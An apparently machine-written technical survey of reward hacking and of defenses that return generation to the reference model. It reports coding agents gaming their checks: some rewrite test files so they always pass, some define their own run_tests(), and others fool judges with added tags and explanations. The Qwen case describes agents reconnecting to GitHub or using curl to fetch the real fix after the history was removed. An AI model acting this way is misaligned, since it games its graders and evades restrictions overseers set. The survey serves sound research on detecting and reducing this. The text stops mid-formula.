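# Handing generation back to the reference model as a defense against reward hacking

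## Reward hacking and the ways to bring the reference model back into generation

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model raises its training score without doing the job that the score is meant to measure. It occurs in chatbots, image generators and software agents, and it usually gets worse as developers train harder against an imperfect score. Developers normally still have the model as it was before that training, called the reference model, and one family of defenses uses it again for part of the generation. Developers can average its weights with those of the trained model, mix the two models' predictions, or let one model start an output and the other finish it.

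*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, from Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), describes reward hacking by a coding agent trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Each task used a real software project as it stood before some fix, and the agent earned its reward by completing the task. Because a project's version history can contain the later fix, the team removed branches, tags and links to the online copy. Late in training, the agents got around this by reconnecting the project to GitHub, or fetching its history again with tools such as curl, to find the real fix. The team couldn't cut off the network, because the agents needed it for legitimate work such as installing packages and reading documentation, so it blocked commands that combined a repository link with a network keyword. The team then checked the logs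 manually and found no more of the behavior.

Other developers have reported similar behavior. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model looking at future commits during RL, and *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that copied the required function from leftover build files. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, closed off every such leak and found that nearly every frontier coding model tested still searched for the answer on hard tasks. The frequency of this behavior keeps changing. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, found mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

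### Proxy reward and true reward

Training optimizes a score called the *proxy reward*, such as whether an answer passes tests or how highly a reward model scores it. A reward model is a second network that predicts how much people would like an answer. The *true reward* is what the designers want. Usually nobody can compute it, so experimenters estimate it with a stronger judge, with measures they kept out of training, or by asking people.

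*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which the proxy reward and the true reward are both exact. The model receives some numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number once. It can edit both the solution file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns True. The true reward is 1 if the expression equals the original target and follows the rules. An attempt with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0 is a hack, for example one that rewrites the test so that it always passes.

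*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, and sometimes while lowering it. *Overoptimization* is the narrower case, the stage of optimization at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by adopting vocabulary the judge favored, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. This is reward hacking but not overoptimization, because nothing got worse. Some definitions of reward hacking would exclude it. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls a proxy hackable only if a model that maximizes it can end up with less true reward than it had before training.

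Reward hacking doesn't require a model to reason about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model with a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. They reserve the term "reward-seeking" for models whose behavior depends on what they believe the grader rewards.

### How the two kinds of model generate

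A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token and appends it, and the longer text is the input for the next draw. In an example from Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, the prompt is "The color of the sky", the first new token is "is" and the second is "blue". Generation stops at a special end token or at a length limit. Writing $\pi$ for the model, $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

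$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An agent adds an outer loop in which the model writes text containing a command, the surrounding software runs the command and appends the result, and the model continues from the longer text.

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure Gaussian noise and removing the noise, typically over tens of steps. At each step it takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image $x_t$, and predicts a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The last step produces the finished image $x_0$. Many recent image generators use flow models, which are closely related and also go from noise to image in steps, and the difference rarely matters here.

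Both processes pass their work so far to the next step in a form another model can read, either text or a noisy image. A second model with the same vocabulary or noise schedule can therefore take over at any step. Both also tend to receive their reward only at the end. In GRPO, a common training method that He and colleagues use for images, every step of a sample gets the same credit, based on how the finished image scored against others made from the same prompt. This training does not separate the steps that produced a real improvement from those that produced an exploit. If these are different steps, using the optimized model for only some steps may help.

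### The reference model and what it may already contain

The *optimized model* is trained to score highly on a reward, and the *reference model* is a frozen copy of it from before that training. The reference model can be a pretrained base, which has only learned to reproduce its training corpus, or a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, which has also learned to imitate example answers.

The reason to trust the reference model is that it was never trained on this particular reward, so training has not strengthened the habits that this reward scores too highly. Measurements mostly support this. In coding experiments from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the base model exploited the grader 0.0% of the time under every system prompt. After RL, the rate reached 49.8% under the prompt that matched training. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3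 and 13.9% for its RL-trained sibling DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats that gap as suggestive evidence about one model family, which seems right, since siblings differ in more than one stage of training.

A behavior with a measured rate of zero can still have a positive probability. As Wahi points out, a language model gives some positive probability to every sequence its vocabulary allows, and RL changes how often a behavior turns up in practice. The commands in the Qwen case are ordinary, and any model trained on code has seen them many times. The reference model could produce them too, but it is much less likely to do so in that situation.

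In the Countdown experiments, Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight off-the-shelf models directly with RL, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% were hacks. Hacking rates were still close to zero after fine-tuning, but several models were exploiting the tests within about 100 steps of RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finished with a hacking rate above 96%, though Llama-3.1-8B never learned the exploit. A fine-tuned checkpoint would therefore look like a clean reference model on a simple count of hacks, even though it already carried the tendency that RL went on to amplify. The model from before fine-tuning would be a safer choice, but it would be worse at the task.

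Pretraining can also give a model a tendency to reward hack. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it could raise or lower how often a model hacks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI in the corpora of 6.9-billion-parameter models and found effects on later behavior, but it measured alignment in general rather than reward hacking. A model that rarely hacks on one test may still hack often on another. The models in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which had been fine-tuned for character but had not yet gone through RL, rarely hacked one coding benchmark, but one of them hacked 23% of the time on a different test.

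### Three kinds of hacking

Loss of diversity is the hardest kind to see, because each output may look fine on its own and the harm shows only across many samples. The optimized model settles on a few high-scoring patterns and repeats them. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used a reward from an object detector to train Janus-Pro, an image model that generates images token by token rather than by diffusion. The model moved toward simple scenes with the requested object in the middle, each of which may satisfy its prompt.

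The second kind is gradual drift in style. Answers get longer or more flattering, or colors get stronger, and each small increment earns a little more reward. Hong and colleagues optimized for a reward model of human preference and got images that were vivid at first and then over-saturated. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger example. A reward for a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, scoring them higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI later found many goblins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A checkpoint fine-tuned on that data would be a poor reference model for this purpose, because an earlier reward had already influenced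 the data.

A discrete exploit gets most of its reward from one decision, often a single command or a few lines of code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the forms common in software tasks, including editing the tests or their expected outputs, changing the test harness's configuration, downloading the official fix, and searching the repository's history for it. Diluting a drift in style by half plausibly leaves half the drift, but a discrete exploit, such as a test file that always returns True, has no partial form, so after dilution each output contains either all of it or none of it.

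*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts hacks by what the model exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment. This classification is useful for designing better rewards, but how a hack is spread over the output matters more for deciding which model should generate which part.

Some faults do not fit this account. Hong and colleagues found duplicated limbs and warped objects under every reward they tried, and they describe these as reward hacking too. But on the benchmark they used to measure realism, Janus-Pro-1B scored lower before RL training than every RL-trained version. Bringing back a reference model cannot fix a fault that the reference model also has.

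### Where the reference model can re-enter

The first place is the weights. *Weight interpolation* builds a single model whose parameters lie between those of the two originals:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{opt}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the reference model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the optimized one. The interpolated model takes no more compute to run than either, but a model with weights halfway between the two is not guaranteed to behave halfway between them.

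Mixing can also happen in the predictions. Both models run at every step, and the software combines what they predict before it draws the next token. The usual combination for text is a *geometric mixture*, which multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1-\alpha}\; \pi_{\text{opt}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha}$$

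A token to which either model assigns very low probability stays fairly unlikely in the mixture. Diffusion models can be mixed in a similar way by combining their predictions at each denoising step. Mixing requires running two models.

A third option leaves out the optimized model. The reference model does all the writing, guided by a reward score. In the simplest version, best-of-n, the reference model writes $n$ candidates and the software returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Every output is then something the reference model wrote unaided, but hacking is still possible because, with enough candidates, even a rare exploit will appear and be selected for its high proxy reward.

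Finally, the reference model can generate part of the output. In a *handoff*, one model generates the first part and another continues from there. The *switch point* is the token, denoising step or agent action at which the second model takes over. A *reference-first* handoff starts with the reference model, and an *optimized-first* handoff starts with the optimized model. Either order can prevent hacking only in the part that the reference model generates. In an optimized-first handoff, the reference model also has to continue from what the optimized model left, which could include a test file it has already altered.

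The standard defense against reward hacking is a *KL penalty*, a term in the training objective, weighted by a number $\beta$, that penalizes the optimized model for its KL divergence from the reference model. *KL divergence* measures, in nats, how much one model's output distribution differs from another's, and is zero when the two are identical. The penalty can suppress hacking, but it also limits useful change. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a heavier penalty reduced hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained base model's. Every method faces some version of this tradeoff, so a fair way to compare methods is by their *frontiers*, meaning the best true reward, or diversity, that each reaches at each level of KL divergence or proxy reward.

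The KL penalty acts only during training. Afterward, the optimized model generates alone, and it keeps any exploit that raised the reward by more than the penalty. Developers have to retrain to change $\beta$, but they can change $\alpha$, $n$ or a switch point without retraining, even if they trained the optimized model with a KL penalty.

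## How to test whether a defense reduces overoptimization

Any defense that hands generation back to the reference model can reduce hacking to the reference model's own rate, because at full strength the reference model generates everything. But that also loses whatever the training achieved. A test therefore has to show that the defense keeps more true reward than cruder ways of limiting optimization, the crudest of which is to stop training earlier.

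The experimenter first chooses a proxy reward and an estimate of the true reward that is not used in training. They then train the reference model without the defense, saving checkpoints, until overoptimization sets in or a known exploit becomes common. Without this run, a defense may seem to work only because the model would not have hacked anyway. Most models in the Countdown experiments never learned to hack when trained directly with RL, so any defense would have looked perfect on them.

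The next step is to vary the strength of the defense by trying several values of $\alpha$ or $\beta$, or several switch points. Each setting gives one point on a plot of true reward against proxy reward, and the best points form the frontier.

The same plot should include checkpoints from the undefended run. Suppose that run has a true reward of 0.7 when its proxy reward is 1.0, but ends with a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 2.0. A defense applied to the final model brings it back to a proxy reward of 1.0 and a true reward of 0.7. This raises the final model's true reward by 0.2, but the developer could have had the same result by keeping the earlier checkpoint.

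Another simple baseline is to choose a model at random for each prompt, using the optimized model with probability $p$ and the reference model otherwise. On a plot of true reward against proxy reward, the averages for this baseline fall on the straight line between the two models. An interpolated model that lands on that line is no better than random selection.

The frontier shows what a defense could achieve if its strength were chosen using the true reward. Developers usually can't measure the true reward, so they also need a rule for choosing the strength without it. They should settle on that rule using one set of prompts and report results on another.

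### The gold reward model

Tracing a frontier takes more ratings than most groups can buy from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized the reference model, a GPT-3 model after supervised fine-tuning, against each proxy with either RL or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score throughout.

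With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and setting the reference model's gold score to zero, the curves that fit were:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, different for each method and unrelated to the interpolation and penalty weights elsewhere in this reference. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains diminish. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The RL formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

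The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. An RL-trained model can therefore be well past its peak but still better than the reference model, and going all the way back to the reference model would then make it worse.

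Gao and colleagues did most of their RL runs without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its weight, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score there did not measurably improve. A heavier penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, an effect they compared to early stopping. They warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO, also discourages moving far from a recent version of the model, even in runs without a KL penalty.

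"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also shows that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only about 10 nats at $n = 60{,}000$, and RL used far more KL for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without improving the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behavior a lot and barely raise KL. Weight interpolation, mixing and handoffs all change a model in different ways, so proxy reward is the better common axis for comparing them.

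### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Later studies have also found that the gold score rises and then falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this pattern with open models, both with the original preference labels and with a quarter of them flipped to imitate disagreement among human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score, and the RL formula fitted them with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

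The evidence for the finding about the KL penalty is more mixed. Coste and colleagues found that the penalty alone stopped overoptimization only at a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. The penalty worked better when the proxy was harder to exploit. When they trained five proxy reward models and scored each answer conservatively, for example by the lowest of the five scores, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score.

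Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) challenge the early-stopping result more directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Starting from a fine-tuned checkpoint, they periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. On a summarization task with a gold reward model, this beat every fixed penalty weight they tried when gold score was plotted against KL divergence. Their 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.2% with an ordinary penalty, but Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no gain (82.0% against 82.5%). Using the reference model differently can therefore improve the tradeoff between gold score and KL divergence, though not reliably. The early-stopping result is still a sensible thing to expect from a plain penalty, and a new defense should have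 to beat it.

The same paper shows why results from a single setting mislead. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school math problems, with a small language model as the judge. After training, accuracy was 20.7% without a penalty and 24.2% with one. But accuracy in the unpenalized run had peaked early, then fallen as the model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and tags. Comparing against that run's last checkpoint doesn't show whether the penalty would have beaten its best one.

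A gold model's scores cannot reveal its own mistakes. In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano both to label the preference data and to judge the final win rates, so if the trained model learned to exploit one of GPT-4.1-Nano's biases, that would count as an improvement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stronger setup in which one model grades during training, a panel of stronger models checks the grades, and a medical benchmark, HealthBench, provides a measure independent of both. With a weak training grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The panel's checks also indicated a problem, and the two results together are much better evidence than either alone.

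For some tasks, a program can compute the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model against seven checkers, each with one deliberate fault, while an exact checker also scored every answer. Comparison with a control run trained on the exact reward shows how much each fault reduced the true reward.

### Held-out rewards for images

No program can compute how good a picture is, so researchers train an image model on one reward and evaluate it on others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) called this cross-reward generalization in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. For example, they trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on an aesthetic quality score and plotted scores from ImageReward, a separate model of human preference, against the aesthetic score during training. If the held-out score falls, or rises much more slowly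 than the training score, the model is probably overoptimized.

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared several RL methods at a roughly matched proxy reward. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with each method until the aesthetic score was near 6.0, then computed twelve other measures. The table gives three of these measures for some of the methods, including their own, SGPO. LPIPS measures how different the images look from one another, and FID measures how far one set of images is from another.

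| Method | Aesthetic score (proxy) | ImageReward (higher is better) | LPIPS (higher is more diverse) | FID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.514 | 0.916 | 0.646 | – |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 0.897 | 0.601 | 95.15 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 0.793 | 0.643 | 63.31 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 0.829 | 0.640 | 72.37 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 0.676 | 0.517 | 101.4 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 0.998 | 0.653 | 49.36 |

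Four of the five trained models here have a lower ImageReward than the original, which is a sign of overoptimization. TDPO and SGPO are less closely matched on proxy reward than they seem, because the original model already scored 5.514. TDPO gained 0.558 and SGPO only 0.453, so some of SGPO's advantage may come from TDPO having trained further. D3PO is a fairer comparison because its proxy reward is almost identical to SGPO's, and SGPO still does much better.

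Diversity is worth measuring, but it can't stand in for the true reward. In these results, DPOK kept nearly all of the original model's diversity, yet its ImageReward fell much further than DDPO's, though it did slightly better than DDPO on two other preference models. A defense that brings back the reference model will usually restore its diversity whether or not the images are good, which limits what the later diversity results for image handoffs can show about quality. FID may have a similar bias. The table has no FID for the original model, which suggests that Yan and colleagues measured the distance from that model's own images. If so, the reference model gets a perfect score by definition.

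Who runs the comparison also matters. Zhang and colleagues introduced TDPO, and in their tests it kept a higher ImageReward than DDPO at the same aesthetic score. In the table above, it is far behind DDPO. The two groups used slightly different base models and each ran its rivals' methods itself, so a ranking from one paper is weak evidence.

Human comparison is the usual check on all these scores. Yan and colleagues showed people images that SGPO and four other models made from the same prompt and random seed, and SGPO had a high win rate against each of the others. Such studies need to be fairly large. Even with perfectly careful raters, it takes about 400 comparisons to tell a 55% win rate from an even split, and human raters often disagree a quarter of the time or more.

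### Exploit rate and honest success in code

An average score doesn't show how often a model uses a discrete exploit, so experimenters count exploits and honest solutions separately. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, using Qwen3-4B and 992 LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. If the model defines its own function with that name, its version replaces the real one. An answer is a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones, and it earns the same reward as a correct solution.

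They trained each setup for 400 steps with ten different random seeds and used three baselines: the model before training, a model trained with the loophole closed, and a model trained with the loophole open and no intervention. They measured performance with the loophole closed, so a model could not raise its score by cheating. They tested monitors that flag suspected hacks during training, not defenses that use the reference model, but the same experimental design would work for interpolation or a handoff.

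Without a monitor, all ten runs ended up hacking, even though training included a KL penalty. Most runs still hacked when a language-model judge or a probe (a small classifier reading the model's internal activations) penalized suspected hacks. Models trained against Qwen3-235B as the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, compared with 19.4% for those trained against the more capable GLM 5.1, although the two judges had been about equally accurate before training. On an easier set of problems, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, so a test on easy problems would count some runs as successes for the defense that would not have hacked without it.

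The benchmark also gives the clearest evidence that judges share flaws. In three runs against the Qwen3-235B judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the model learned to add reassuring explanations and printed test results. Wong and colleagues then gave the same answers to three judges not used in training. Those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%, so using a different judge for evaluation removed only a small part of the problem.

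A model that has become worse at its task can look safer if a test counts only exploits. Wong and colleagues found that 40% of runs with the heaviest probe penalty ended up giving only wrong answers. Counting exploits alone would have scored those runs as successes, so they counted a run as hacking if its rate of correct answers fell below half the starting rate. They also recorded failed attempts, in which the model replaced the tests but its code didn't pass even the replacements. This category matters for any defense that mixes two models, because the mixture can garble an exploit halfway through, which lowers the exploit rate even though the model still attempted the exploit.

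If every passing answer is either an honest solution or an exploit, then at equal pass rates, fewer exploits mean more honest solutions. When pass rates differ, the exploit rate alone is weak evidence of whether honest solutions increased. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is a good example of reporting both rates. Closing off files and other shortcuts that agents had been exploiting cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task success did not fall. Models with almost no exploits on the benchmark's standard tasks exploited more often on harder variants. The benchmark ran each model on only 40 standalone tasks, so even zero exploits in 40 runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true exploit rate as high as 7%.

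## The KL penalty: what it guarantees and where it fails

For a prompt $x$ and a proxy reward $r$, training with a KL penalty maximizes:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Exactly one distribution over answers maximizes this. It is the reference model's probability times an exponential of the reward, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one:

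$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes when $\pi = \pi^*$. Real training usually stops before it gets there, but the formula describes what the penalty permits given enough training. Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes $Z$:

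$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The KL-penalized optimum gives zero probability to any output that the reference model never produces, whatever its reward. This guarantee matters little for language models, which give some probability to almost every output. If an exploit has reference probability $p$ and earns $\Delta$ more proxy reward than every other output, it makes up more than half of the optimum's outputs once $\Delta > \beta \log((1-p)/p)$. This threshold grows only logarithmically as the exploit gets rarer, so an exploit that is a thousand times rarer needs only about $7\beta$ more reward to reach it.

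With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative odds between answers that earn equal proxy rewards. This matters for code, where an exploit often earns exactly what a correct solution earns. If the reference model solves a problem far more often than it cheats on it, the optimal policy does too, so exploits should take over mainly on problems that the reference model almost never solves. The drawback, as He and colleagues point out in their work on GARDO, is that a new kind of image stays rare if the reference model rarely makes it, even when it scores as well as a familiar one.

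All of this assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same outputs. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) studies image generators whose training breaks that assumption by applying the reward to finished images and the penalty to versions with noise added. In its toy example, the reference model's outputs form two equal groups, and the reward is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. At a penalty weight of 1, the correct optimum puts 73% of outputs in the rewarded group. The mismatched objective puts all of them there, because noise blurs the two groups together and so reduces the penalty for abandoning one.

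### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The formula needs $Z$ to be finite, and it may not be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into the true reward plus an error and studied heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. If the reference model's proxy rewards have such a tail, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$ and the penalized objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any average proxy reward, however high, some model then reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

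The construction raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and scales down the rest. Those outputs add at least about $c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With an exponential tail, that logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so the divergence does not approach zero. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly, and the divergence approaches zero as $t$ rises. For $c = 1$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the divergence is about 1 nat if the tail probability is $e^{-t}$ and about 0.013 nats if it is $1/t^3$. The resulting model behaves like the reference model 999 times in 1,000, and the other time produces an output with a very high score and no particular merit. "Catastrophic" here means that the true reward ends up no higher than the reference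 model's. This result requires the true reward itself to have a light tail.

This proves that such models exist, but RL won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too. The problem can't arise with a bounded reward, such as one that depends only on whether the tests pass. But bounding a reward can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

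They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed. A search for adversarial text found sequences with higher scores, but they were so improbable that producing the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so this is only moderate evidence that the tails are light.

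If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimum's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. But Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence is the assumption that fails in practice. They describe a case in which large errors occur only among outputs of middling quality. Selecting harder for the proxy then picks out more of those outputs, and quality never gets past the middling range. Light tails are therefore not enough, and nobody has a good way to check for independence without access to the true reward.

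### Staying close to an imitator

Another objection is that the reference model only learned to imitate people, so staying close to it does not guarantee staying close to them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose trusted people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because its data could not rule the action out. The optimized model can take that action just as often without any KL penalty, even though its KL divergence from the people is infinite. Imitation training keeps the divergence of the people from the imitator small, but this barely limits the divergence of the optimized model from the people.

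Their main theorem concerns how an idealized Bayesian imitator handles new situations. The imitator assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, with more weight on shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then maximizes reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant's program is only a few bits longer, say $k$ bits. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so the imitator must keep giving the variants at least about $2^{-k}$ of the weight. An optimized model can therefore wait for the event and switch to near-maximal reward with a KL divergence of only about $k$ bits, however well the people behaved. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

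No language model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained base model. The optimized model wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the reference model wrote the student's, and the reward was a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They set a hard limit on the total KL divergence over a 256-token episode instead of using a penalty.

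With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because the reference model also assigns high probability to silence once a conversation has fallen silent. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the reference model's teacher in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat model and 88.7% with the 20-nat model.

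A KL divergence of ten nats is enough to make an event with probability 1 in 22,000 nearly certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the imitator was probably more likely to do this than the people it learned from. Longer episodes with the same total KL limit had at least as large a share of silent replies, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. The total over an episode is therefore the quantity to monitor, which matters for agents that write very long outputs.

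The experiment supports the claim that a policy that starts as an imitator can reach simple, unhuman behavior with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the more worrying claim that the simplest near-optimal behavior in a new situation would be dangerous. The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a policy that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people it imitates. But nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

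### Chi-squared and occupancy penalties

If the KL penalty is too small for outputs that the reference model rarely produces, a steeper penalty such as chi-squared divergence might help. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the optimized model's outputs, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1 (some authors also halve it). If an optimized model uses an exploit in 1% of its outputs and the reference model uses it in one output in a billion, the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

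Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, worked out how adding a chi-squared penalty changes the optimum. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a KL penalty alone lets an output's probability grow by a factor of up to about $\exp(R/\beta)$. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to about $1 + R/\beta$. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11. They also proved that, when trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, their method is competitive with any model whose answers are well covered by the reference model's data. Ordinary KL-penalized training lacks this guarantee.

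The limit also applies to legitimate solutions. If the reference model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, the same chi-squared penalty would limit the optimized model to roughly once in 1,000. That may be acceptable for training a chatbot's style, where good answers are already common, but it would defeat the purpose of much RL on hard problems.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a second change. They penalize differences in the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of situations and actions that a model encounters as it runs, instead of differences in its choices at each step. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference model, $\Delta$ the improvement over the reference model, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each reward under the reference model. They proved that:

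$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

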